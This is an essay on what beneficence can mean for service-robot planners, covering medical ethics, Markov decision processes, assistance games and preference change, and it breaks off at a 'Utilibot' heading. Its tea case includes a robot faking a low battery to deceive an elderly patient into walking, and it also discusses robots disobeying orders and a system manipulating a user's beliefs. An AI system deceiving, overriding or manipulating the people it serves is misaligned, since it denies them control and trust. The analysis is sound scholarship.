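# Beneficence in service robots: what it can mean and how each meaning becomes a planning objective

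## What is beneficence, and how does a robot's planner choose what to do?

Beneficence is the principle that one should act for the good of others. It has a long history in moral philosophy and a shorter one in medical ethics. It is also an obvious principle to want in a service robot, which does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, at home, in care or in public places. The robot's planner is the program that chooses a sequence of actions from a model of what each action does. To act on the principle, the planner needs a condition it can check or a quantity it can add up. Somebody therefore has to decide what a person's good consists in (what they ask for, how well their life goes, what they are able to do) and express it in the planner's terms, and this choice changes how the robot behaves.

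### Beneficence and its neighbours

In ordinary speech, beneficence suggests mercy, kindness and charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, ethical theory uses the word more broadly, to cover nearly every norm, disposition and action that aims at other people's good. A *principle* of beneficence is narrower. It states an obligation to help others further their important and legitimate interests, often by preventing or removing harm. Benevolence is the character trait of being disposed to help. A benevolent person can help badly, and Kant held that people have a duty to help others, according to their means, whether or not they feel any warmth about it. Separating beneficence from benevolence is useful in robotics because one can ask whether a machine's actions benefit anyone without first settling whether it has a character.

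Medical ethics gave the principle its working form. In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects, and in 1979 the commission's Belmont Report appeared. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* carries the text (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services). The commission named three principles:

- Respect for persons asks researchers to give weight to people's considered choices, to leave them free to act on those choices unless they would clearly harm others, and to protect people who have less ability to decide for themselves.
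- Beneficence asks for efforts to secure people's well-being. The commission read it as an obligation, stronger than charity, with two rules: do no harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms.
- Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens.

The two rules of beneficence conflict. A researcher can't learn what helps, or even what hurts, without exposing someone to risk, so a strict ban on harm would end the search for benefits. The commission stated this problem but offered no formula for solving it.

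The first edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, also dates from 1979. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, they split Belmont's principle of beneficence into two: nonmaleficence, the principle that one should not cause harm, and beneficence, the principle that one should protect and promote well-being. Respect for autonomy (a person's ability and right to run their own life) and justice bring the total to four.

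There are good reasons to separate beneficence from nonmaleficence. Rules against harm are prohibitions that everyone must follow impartially, and they can support criminal law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules of beneficence demand positive action, leave some room for partiality, and seldom justify punishing people who fall short. A robot that never leaves its charging dock plainly does nothing for beneficence. It seems to satisfy nonmaleficence, though that conclusion turns out to be too hasty.

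What remained under beneficence still combined two activities. A summary of the four principles in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* lists preventing and removing harm, doing and promoting good, and also weighing an action's possible goods against its possible harms. Munyaradzi (2012), in *Critical reflections on the principle of beneficence in biomedicine*, credits Beauchamp with the distinction between *positive beneficence*, which means providing benefits, and *utility*, which means balancing them against harms. Handing a patient a walking frame provides a benefit, but deciding whether the exercise is worth the risk of a fall requires weighing benefit against harm, which needs a common scale or at least a ranking.

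Munyaradzi points out that the principle of utility, with no other principle to limit it, would justify hastening one patient's death to supply organs to five others. He treats beneficence as a *prima facie* duty, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for a duty that binds unless it conflicts, on a particular occasion, with one that is equally strong or stronger. Someone then has to judge case by case how strong each duty is. In medical research, according to Bryant's *Benefits, Ethics, and Risks*, a review board makes its own assessment of risks and benefits, and the investigator then explains both to potential subjects, who decide for themselves. A robot in a kitchen has no review board. It may be able to ask the person, if its designer gave it that option, but otherwise it uses a balance of risks and benefits that someone set beforehand.

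### Is helping a duty or an ideal?

Philosophers disagree about whether people are obliged to help others. Bernard Gert held that moral rules forbid causing harm, but that helping, outside special roles, is an ideal, which is admirable to follow but not required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mainstream view is that avoiding harm and helping others are distinct obligations. In one influential formulation, helping is obligatory when someone risks significant damage to a basic interest, the helper's action is necessary and likely to prevent that damage, the action poses no significant risk or burden to the helper, and the benefit outweighs any burden.

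Peter Singer asks for far more. In his early work, he argues that people in prosperous countries must prevent bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance, which means donating until further gifts would cause them as much suffering as they relieve. Liam Murphy limits the demand to a fair share, the amount that would produce the best outcome if everybody did their part, and denies that one's share grows when others fail to give. *Distributive Justice and Beneficence* distinguishes an imperfect duty to contribute substantially over a lifetime, which lets people choose when and how, from a duty of rescue that binds every agent.

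Much of this disagreement concerns how much the helper must sacrifice, and a robot has no income or life plans to sacrifice, though the time and battery it spends on one person are unavailable to its owner and to others waiting for it. Gert's exception for roles seems to matter more here. He accepts that a nurse has duties to help that a passer-by lacks. A care robot does some of a nurse's work, so even on his view the people who deploy it plausibly owe its users some help. An imperfect duty leaves the helper to decide which help to give, and a designer has to specify how the robot's planner makes that decision.

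### What counts as a benefit?

*Distributive Justice and Beneficence* defines benefiting someone as making them better off than they would otherwise have been, and harming them as making them worse off. Applying this definition requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the robot's help. A robot that brings lunch to a woman who would have gone hungry has clearly benefited her. If she would have cooked for herself, the robot has saved her some trouble but may have deprived her of some exercise and a hobby. The definition also requires an account of being well off, and philosophers usually sort these accounts into three families. Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they enjoy it. Objective-list theories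 hold that goods such as health, knowledge and friendship improve a life even for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them.

A man with a bad back turns down a painkiller because he wants a clear head for his granddaughter's visit. Three robots could all try to benefit him and still act differently. One that aims to make him feel better this afternoon has a reason to offer the tablet again. A hedonist who looks further ahead might agree with the man, if the visit will bring more pleasure than the tablet would save in pain. A robot that aims to satisfy his desires doesn't offer it again. The third uses an objective list of what is good for people, so its choice depends on what is on the list and how much time with family counts against physical comfort.

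Doctors and patients have the same disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a professional's idea of a benefit can differ sharply from the patient's, and where patients' differing views are each reasonable, one can't define medical benefit independently of their judgement. Edmund Pellegrino, by contrast, confined medical benefit to healing and related care, which excludes purely cosmetic surgery, for example. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues more generally that in principlism, Beauchamp and Childress's approach, making a principle specific and weighing it against the others both require a view about what is good for people, which the four principles don't include. A doctor without such a view can still fall back on training and conversation, but a planner has only what its designers put in.

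Guidelines for artificial intelligence adopted the word but mostly left this gap open. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 84 documents from companies, governments, research institutions and other bodies. They found beneficence in 41, nonmaleficence in 60 and transparency in 73. The 41 is a generous count because they included any appeal to benefits, well-being, peace or the common good. The documents often mentioned promoting good but rarely defined it. Among those that did, some referred to human flourishing and others to economic prosperity or the augmentation of human senses. The intended beneficiaries also varied, and included customers, society, humanity, "all sentient creatures" and the planet. The survey is now a historical record of the field's first principles. The documents it covers would have given a robot designer very little help in choosing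 an objective.

### Even "do no harm" is hard to specify

In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) start with nonmaleficence, which looks simpler than beneficence, and show how much work even that takes. They have healthcare robots mainly in mind, and they want the principle built in because a professional shouldn't be able to shed an obligation by delegating the task. A nurse who must not harm a patient may hand a job to a robot only if she can reasonably believe that the robot won't harm the patient either.

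Before a robot can avoid causing harm, its designers have to specify which harms count as its doing. Hutler and colleagues describe these harms as falling within the robot's "sphere of responsibility". A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall on the upper floor, but it may well be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive the fall. A robot can also cause harm by failing to act. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge in the wound has caused the infection that follows, because it had taken on the task. For the same reason, the robot in its charging dock can cause harm by staying there once somebody relies on it to bring medicine.

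The designers then need a catalogue of harms, which the paper calls a "harm ontology". A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe causes a nuisance, but a shop-cleaning robot that knocks away an old person's cane with much the same motion may cause a serious injury. On this approach, danger depends on how an attribute of an object relates to a vulnerability of a person, so the robot needs a model of both. The catalogue also has to cover emotional, financial and dignitary harms. For example, people grow attached to robots, and a robot can distress someone through that attachment.

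A robot could not work out which harms matter in a given context from a catalogue alone, even a complete one. Surgery requires incisions, which would be damage in most other settings, but a nicked artery is unacceptable even in surgery. Hutler and colleagues add that a robot may not be responsible for harm that a competent adult chooses to risk, because it is important to let people make their own decisions. They regard some trade-offs, such as facial recognition against privacy, as political questions that democratic institutions should decide because no engineer or ethicist can settle them alone.

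The argument is conceptual and was not tested on a robot. Some of the researchers were developing software to recognise hazards in a scene, which suggests that they think the problems are tractable. The researchers would also leave ethically complex tasks to human professionals, which reduces the problem, but the robot would still have to recognise those tasks. The examples are ordinary cases and seem to me to require no special theory. If the prohibition takes this much specifying, beneficence takes more, because it needs most of the same specification as well as an account of what is good.

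### How a planner chooses

*Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots* (Walker, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses the request "Grab a fruit from the kitchen" to illustrate what a planner does. The planner starts from a *state*, a description of everything its model tracks. In this case, the robot is in the living room with an empty gripper, and an apple is on the kitchen counter. The planner also has a set of *actions*, each with conditions under which the robot can do it and effects on the state. To grasp the apple, the robot must be in the kitchen with an empty gripper, and afterwards the apple is in the gripper. The *goal* is a condition that the plan must bring about, here that the user has a fruit. The planner uses its model to search for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds, such as going to the kitchen, grasping the apple, returning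 and handing it to the user.

Usually many sequences of actions would work, so designers attach a *cost* to each action, such as the seconds it takes, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. Walker and colleagues mention lifts and "the available supply of human patience" among the limited resources a planner should account for. Nothing outside the model affects the choice, so if the user is allergic to apples but the state doesn't represent allergies, the planner can still choose the apple plan.

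So far every action has had a certain effect. Real homes are less obliging, and the standard mathematical model for uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states *s*;
- a set of actions *a*;
- a probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a *reward* R(*s*, *a*), a number that the planner adds up and tries to make large (a cost is a negative reward);
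- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. Since the robot can't know in advance which states it will reach, a fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough. The solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum in this equation:

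V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ · Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*) ]

V(*s*), the value of being in state *s*, is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the states that action may lead to, each weighted by its probability. Σ adds up these weighted values over all possible next states *s′*.

Probabilities can change which route a planner chooses. Suppose the hall route to the kitchen takes 20 seconds, but 30% of the time someone is blocking it and the robot has to turn back, for a total of 90 seconds. The dining room route always takes 35 seconds. The hall route's expected time is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 41 seconds, so the dining room route is better (ignoring discounting over such a short trip). A planner that assumed the hall was clear would have chosen the hall route.

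The discount factor γ can matter a great deal for beneficence. With one step per minute and γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a day from now counts for roughly one two-millionth of its undiscounted value. A planner with that setting will give almost no weight to tomorrow's health compared with this minute's comfort, even if nobody intended that priority.

Planning under uncertainty also takes more computation. Walker and colleagues judged that, with the methods of 2019, a robot with a full probabilistic planner would have answered its users more slowly than one that assumed the effects of its actions were certain.

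### Four places to put a value

Walker and colleagues want planners in which designers can easily encode and tune ethical principles. Their list comes from a European Commission report and consists of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It does not include beneficence. They leave open how to encode a principle, and that choice changes what the robot does. The four main options are a goal, a cost or reward, a constraint, or a place in a priority order.

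Suppose a robot has to fetch a glass of water at night, and the value in question is a child's sleep. The short route passes the child's bedroom, takes 20 seconds, and makes 5 units of noise. The long route takes 60 seconds and makes 1 unit. These figures are invented too.

The designer could add the goal that the child is asleep when the errand ends. If the child is already awake, the planner must then find a way to get the child back to sleep or report that it has no plan.

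If noise is treated as a cost, the planner adds it to time, and the total is seconds + *w* × noise. Here *w* is a *weight*, which sets how much of one good the planner gives up for another. The total is 20 + 5*w* for the short route and 60 + *w* for the long one. These are equal at *w* = 10, so the robot takes the short route past the bedroom if the weight is below 10 and the long route if it is above. Whoever chooses *w* is deciding how many seconds' delay a unit of noise is worth.

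A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever breaking it would gain. "Never make more than 2 units of noise" rules out the bedroom route even if the water is urgent. If a chair also blocks the long route, no acceptable plan is left and the robot doesn't deliver the water.

A priority order ranks the aims, and a lower aim only decides between plans that tie on the higher ones. Among the plans that deliver the water, the planner picks the quietest, or the fastest of those that are equally quiet. The robot takes the long route here as well. But when the chair blocks that route, the robot goes past the bedroom, because that is now the quietest way to deliver the water. The weakness of a priority order is that no saving of time can make up for any extra noise, so a third route that took ten minutes would beat the 60-second one even if it were only very slightly quieter.

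### The tea case

An example with few enough numbers to work by hand lets one compare the readings of beneficence directly. Ruth is 78 and recovering from a hip fracture. She has full decision-making capacity, which means that she can understand, weigh and communicate the decision in question. Her physiotherapist wants her to walk. Ruth asks the robot to bring her tea, and the robot has four options:

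| Option | Request met | Comfort | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the tea | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B. Offer to walk with her, and fetch it if she declines | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| C. Refuse openly | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| D. Pretend the battery is low, so that she walks | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The first column shows how far the robot does what Ruth asked, the second how comfortable the episode is for her, and the third how much it contributes to her recovery. Higher scores are better. All the numbers are invented, and different numbers could give different answers. Row B gives a single set of scores for the offer, even though Ruth might accept or decline it.

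Options C and D are both paternalistic because the robot acts against Ruth's wishes for her own good. In D, it does so by deceiving her. The three columns don't record the deception or the fact that it is Ruth's decision whether to walk, so a planner that uses only those columns cannot take either into account.

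## Does helping a person mean doing what they ask?

Desire theories hold that a benefit is whatever the person wants, so Ruth, not the robot's designer, decides whether tea is good for her. She can also usually see whether the robot did what she wanted, and correct it if it didn't. The hard part is finding out what she wants. A planner can learn this from her commands, from preferences she stated in advance, or from her behaviour.

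### Commands and settings

In the first version, the command becomes the goal. When Ruth asks for tea, the goal is a cup of tea within her reach. If only the request column of the tea case counts, option A wins by 10 to 9, because offering to walk with her delays the tea.

A goal like this leaves out whatever Ruth didn't think to mention, such as wanting the tea hot. People also misstate what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a textbook vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is therefore to dump the dirt and clean it up again. The vacuum's designer made that mistake, but a user's spoken command can go wrong in the same way.

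In the second version, stated preferences become costs. For the night-time errand past the child's bedroom, the householder rather than the designer would set the weight on noise. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, call this *customisation*, meaning changes to the robot that the user specifies explicitly. They think it may be more transparent than inference, since the changes follow directly from the user's decisions. But it takes effort, it disadvantages people without the time, skill or confidence to adjust settings, and the values don't change until the user updates them. It also requires numbers that hardly anyone knows, such as how many seconds' delay a unit of noise is worth to them, though most people could say which of two errands they preferred.

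### Inferring what the person wants

The third version uses evidence of that kind. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a record of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in giving that reward function to a robot as its own. First, a robot that watches people drink coffee in the morning would learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the method assumes the person is doing the task efficiently, as if alone. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee will be less efficient, because they will stop to explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

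Their alternative is now usually called an *assistance game*. It extends the Markov decision process to two players, a person and a robot, who both receive the same reward R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions and θ is a set of parameters that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities as it watches the person act. The robot's learning and the person's teaching both raise the shared reward, so the designer doesn't have to specify either behavior separately.

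A person can sometimes get more useful help from a robot by choosing a slightly worse action that better conveys her preferences. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. θ is 0.52, but the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she does what would be best in isolation, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. Making one of each instead is worth 0.04 less, but the robot then concludes that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

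Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who can't observe θ, which is part of the state. The best joint behaviour then depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ. Such problems are still very hard to solve, so assistance games stayed small for years.

### When should a robot disobey?

A robot that infers what people want will sometimes conclude that they have given the wrong order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when it should act on that conclusion. In their model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. She makes mistakes, and the probability that she orders action *a* is proportional to exp(Q(*a*)/β),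 where Q(*a*) is the action's true value to her. With β near zero she almost always gives the best order, and with a very large β she orders almost at random.

The researchers compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and does whatever is best on that estimate. If its model of the person is correct, the estimating robot never does worse on average, and it does strictly better unless the person always gives the best order. That it never does worse is almost true by construction, since a robot that maximises expected reward can always choose to obey. More uncomfortably, it can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and as its estimate improves it ends up following only those orders that were best anyway.

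All of this depends on whether the robot's model of the person includes what she cares about. Suppose Ruth asks for her tea in her late husband's mug. The mug keeps heat better than the china cup but worse than the flask, and the robot's model distinguishes containers only by how well they keep heat. The flask is best if she likes her tea hot and the cup is best if she likes it cool, so the mug is never the best choice, whatever weight she gives to heat. The robot therefore treats her request as a mistake and brings something else.

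Milli and colleagues found this effect in simulations. Robots whose models lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still did better than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few. Milli and colleagues also devised a check for missing features. If its features are right, a robot that picks the weights under which the observed orders are most probable should almost always agree with the first order it receives. The robot can therefore obey for an initial period, treat each of those orders as if it were the first, and count how often it would have agreed. If the share is well below one, its model is probably missing something and it should go on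 obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

The people were simulated, with errors that followed the exponential formula, and the researchers accept that real people's errors are less regular. The robots also couldn't ask questions. I would still take seriously the practical advice to lean towards obedience while the robot's model is poor.

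### Can a robot solve an assistance game?

The first assistance games had a handful of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sped up exact solutions by several orders of magnitude and allowed for people who make mistakes, but the problems remained small. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses without seeing the plan. A standard learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The researchers' own method trains a network to predict the person's actions and the reward, then uses those predictions to search ahead.

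They tested it first with a simulated builder. Alone, the builder completed 71% of the house in 200 building actions, and with the assistant it completed 80% in 158. In a study with real players, people also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learned from corrections too. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. But the method depends on an accurate model of how people behave, and every Minecraft player in the experiment had a definite house to build, while Ruth may not have decided what she wants.

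A robot can also fail to help because it starts out too confident in the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The person can place a block on top or at the side. Only the side placement suits the shape she wants, but either placement would suit the other shape. A robot that reads her action literally, as the efficient move of someone working alone, treats a side placement as only modest evidence for the shape she wants. If the robot initially gives that shape a probability of *b*, a side placement raises it to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). A starting probability of 0.25 therefore rises to at most 0.4, which is below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape whichever placement she chooses.

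They propose a robot that also considers why she didn't do something else. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by building upwards, so the side placement is strong evidence for the first shape. For a particular class of games, they prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy. They tested it only on the block example. Earlier critics worried that a robot that reads actions as signals will misread people who aren't signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do.

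Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. They give efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more, under a standard assumption in computer science. The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which would be demanding for Ruth. Her wants can change from round to round, but the changes can't depend on what the assistant has done. Without this condition, they prove, there are fundamental limits on learning to help well.

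### Helping unasked

Robots that wait for a request will miss some of what people want. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people assembled a puzzle with a robot arm, but the researchers had hidden one of the 32 pieces. Participants could call a remote human assistant at any time by saying "need help". On average they asked 2.1 minutes after realising they needed help, and two never asked. In interviews, 11 were open to help from a robot and only six to help from a person, though none of them had received a robot's help with the missing piece.

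*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) sorts assistance into three levels by how much the robot has to work out for itself.

| Level | What the robot knows | What it must infer |
|---|---|---|
| L0, reactive | The goal and how the person will act | Neither of these |
| L1, collaborative | The goal | How the person will go about it |
| L2, unprompted | Only the situation and past behaviour | The person's goals, now and later, and how they will pursue them |

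At L2, the robot first has to decide what counts as a goal (such as "pick up an apple" or "make breakfast") and which of the person's actions belong to which goal. It then has to infer what the person is doing now, predict what they will want next, and judge which help is worth disturbing them for.

Researchers had usually tested such robots against fixed recordings of people's routines. Patel and Chernova instead used three simulated households in which a language model played the user, who could accept the robot's help, undo it or redirect it. Two earlier systems had scored 0.63 and 0.68 on recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both correct help and few missed opportunities. In the simulated households, they scored 0.22 and 0.002. The simulated users had to undo so much of the second system's help that their workload more than doubled. Patel and Chernova's own system, GAP, saved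 a net 18% of the users' actions and disturbed 12%. A robot that knew the users' future moves would have saved 44%.

These tests treated every action as an equal burden, so each action the robot took over counted as reducing the person's burden. The framework allows for people who enjoy a task, but the experiments didn't use that option. If Ruth wants to make her own tea and the robot makes it first, that still counts as reducing her burden unless she undoes it.

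Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, address a related ambiguity. When people set out a mug, some want coffee and others want hot water for tea. Their robot keeps written notes on its user's routine, and a vision-language model revises the notes each night from the day's video. In a five-day test on a breakfast and desk routine, the delay before the robot recognised a need fell from about five seconds to one. However, it proposed unneeded help more often than the more cautious systems did. A delay of a few seconds matters little at breakfast, and I am not sure that most people would accept the extra interruptions to avoid it.

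### The tea case: when is it worth asking?

A robot that is unsure what Ruth wants can ask her. Let *p* be the chance that she would, on reflection, rather walk to the kitchen than have the robot bring the tea. The values are again invented.

| Action | She wants tea brought | She would rather walk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tea | 10 | 4 | 10 − 6*p* |
| Help her up unasked | 3 | 9 | 3 + 6*p* |
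| Ask first | 9 | 8 | 9 − *p* |

Asking loses 1 point but then gets the better of the other two results, so it scores 9 or 8, an average of 9 − *p*. That is more than fetching's 10 − 6*p* when *p* is above 1/5, and more than the 3 + 6*p* for helping her up when *p* is below 6/7. If *p* is zero, fetching wins by 10 to 9, as it did on requests alone. The range isn't symmetrical because fetching by mistake scores 5 points less than the right action, while pulling a woman with a sore hip out of her chair by mistake scores 7 less.

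A higher penalty for asking narrows the range of *p* in which asking is best. If Ruth has already answered the same question three times today and the penalty is now 2, asking is best only for *p* between 2/5 and 5/7. Above a penalty of about 2.9, it is never best. The calculation also assumes that her answer matches what she would want on reflection. Suppose that half the time when she would rather walk, she is tired and tells the robot to bring the tea anyway. With the original penalty of 1, asking is then worth only 5.5 in that column, and the range shrinks to between 0.4 and about 0.63.

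### Which wants should count?

Tired answers are a mild case of an old difficulty for desire theories, which is that people can want things that seem bad for them by their own standards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that follows the latest command orders the food, and one that gives priority to standing instructions refuses. If helping Alice means doing what she wants, it is still unclear which the assistant should do, because she wanted both.

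Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change over time, including in response to the machine's actions. The designer must choose which version of the person evaluates the result. One option is to judge each moment by what the person wants then. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100, so over a long enough period the best policy is to convert him. Another option is to judge everything by his initial preferences. That protects the original Bob, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one. The researchers compared eight such rules. Each either rewarded influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the machine could do nothing in many situations.

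A home robot could change people's wants without any such scheme. *Personalisation*, as Andriella and colleagues define it, means inferring and continually updating a model of one particular user. Imagine that a robot brings Ruth her tea every day. She walks less, walking gets harder, and she asks for tea more often. The robot's model assigns a higher probability to her liking to have things brought to her, and its predictions get better. On the preference reading, this looks like success. Andriella and colleagues trace the risk to the design stage, when developers decide how much initiative the robot takes, what it may infer and what it optimises. They add that in some studies robots have been more persuasive than computers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues exclude cases like Ruth's from their guarantee, since her wants now depend on what the robot did before.

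Low expectations can shape what people want before any robot arrives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on the economist Amartya Sen and later work to argue that choices reflect adaptation, social institutions and power as well as welfare. A man in a care home whose carers never have time to take him outside may stop wanting to go, and a robot that learns from his behaviour will infer that he prefers to stay indoors. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about care, obedience and speaking up for themselves. A woman who has spent her life waiting on others may ask for very little, and a robot that only does what she asks will then give her little help. *Position* (2026) argues that a system which encodes people's adaptations to bad institutions helps to preserve those institutions.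 Its evidence includes surveys about bribery and getting jobs through connections, which are only indirectly relevant to robots in the home.

The argument can be taken too far, because most people adapt their wants to their circumstances, often sensibly. A climber who takes up chess after an injury may love chess. A robot can't tell from his behaviour alone whether he has come to enjoy chess or has just given up on climbing.

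### Informed preferences and what they cost

Defenders of the preference reading can answer most of these cases by counting only the wants a person would have if they knew the relevant facts, understood the alternatives and had time to think. Alice's craving may not pass that test. The man in the care home might want to go out if he knew that somebody would take him. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that goes with an "informed, reflectively endorsed, and revisable commitment". I find the reply fairly persuasive as philosophy, because it keeps the person in charge of what counts as their good and resembles what a considerate friend does.

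Informed preferences are hard for a robot to use because nobody observes them. The robot has to infer them from behaviour, and the inference depends on what the designer assumes about people's mistakes. Suppose Ruth asks for tea, and her robot starts with *p*, the probability that she would on reflection rather walk, at 1/2. One designer assumes that she asks 90% of the time when she really wants the tea brought, and 20% of the time when she would on reflection rather walk. After her request, *p* falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18, and the robot fetches the tea. Another designer thinks pain often makes her ask against her informed preference, and sets the second figure at 80%. Then *p* is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.47, and the robot checks with her. Even after five such requests, treated as independent evidence, *p* would be about 0.36 and the second robot would still check. The robot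 can't learn from more requests of the same kind which designer was right.

The robot could get better evidence by reminding Ruth what the physiotherapist said before it asks what she wants, or by asking her in the evening whether she was glad of the tea, though by then the day's help may already have changed her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that assistance games treat facts about behaviour as norms. It adds that if some values can't be compared on a common scale, there is no "true" reward function for more data to find. That may be right about a whole life, but to choose between tea and a walk, the robot needs only a rough ranking for this afternoon, which Ruth can probably supply.

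But someone still has to decide which conditions make a preference informed. Pain might be clouding Ruth's judgement when she asks the robot for tea, or it might be a good reason for her to stay in her chair. A designer who writes either answer into the model of her mistakes has already judged what is good for her.

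## Does it mean raising the person's well-being?

A designer can also make that judgement openly and tell the robot to serve Ruth's interests. A benefit is then whatever makes her life go better, and her request for tea is only evidence of what that might be. If sitting all afternoon is bad for her, it is still bad even if she has thought it over and wants to sit. The planner needs a number for how well her life is going. Doctors have long had a duty to promote their patients' well-being, and they still disagree about what such a number should measure.

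### What doctors count as a benefit

Bester argues in *Beneficence, Interests, and Wellbeing in Medicine* (2020) that "benefit" can mean either progress towards the patient's own goals and wishes or an improvement by objective criteria. In one of his cases, a woman asks a doctor to amputate her arm because it is "filled with evil". He stipulates that she has decision-making capacity and no delusion. He thinks a purely subjective view implies that the amputation would be good for her, which is hard to believe. He therefore proposes that well-being in medicine has two components, objective functioning or health and the patient's own view of her good, and that doctors have to weigh one against the other. Later in 2020, he defended both components against his critics in *The Two Components of Beneficence and Wellbeing in Medicine*.

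One of those critics, the philosopher David DeGrazia, agrees with most of Bester's practical judgements in *Value Theory, Beneficence, and Medical Decision-Making* (2020) but thinks the theory is confused. He argues that a sensible subjective account wouldn't recommend the amputation, because the belief that evil can fill an arm is a delusion, and losing the arm would bring pain and disability that psychiatric treatment would probably spare her. He says much the same about Sarah, who is 20 and enjoys smoking partly because it annoys respectable people. If she would prefer to quit once she fully understood what smoking will do to her, then smoking is bad for her by her own standards. This is the informed-preference test again, and a doctor can use it to object to her smoking without relying on an objective list.

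DeGrazia's other complaint matters more for robots. In the objective component of his account, Bester directs doctors to things like freedom from pain, a longer life, working organs and the ability to make one's own decisions. DeGrazia points out that these are all-purpose means that help people live well, whatever living well consists in. Subjective and objective theorists agree that they are useful, so we can't determine what well-being is by listing them.

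That agreement helps a robot designer, because a planner that keeps Ruth free of pain and helps her hip heal will usually benefit her on any theory. But when two items on the list conflict, as comfort and recovery do in the tea case, the planner needs to weight one against the other, and the theories can imply different weights.

In DeGrazia's own account, well-being comes from enjoyment or contentment and from satisfying desires that make a difference to a person's life story. Both count for more when they are based on reality rather than illusion. Malik and Conroy, whose reply appeared alongside DeGrazia's, accept Bester's two components. They would leave the balance between them to practical wisdom, the trained judgement of a doctor who knows the patient and the situation, but a planner can't rely on that judgement.

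### Utilibot

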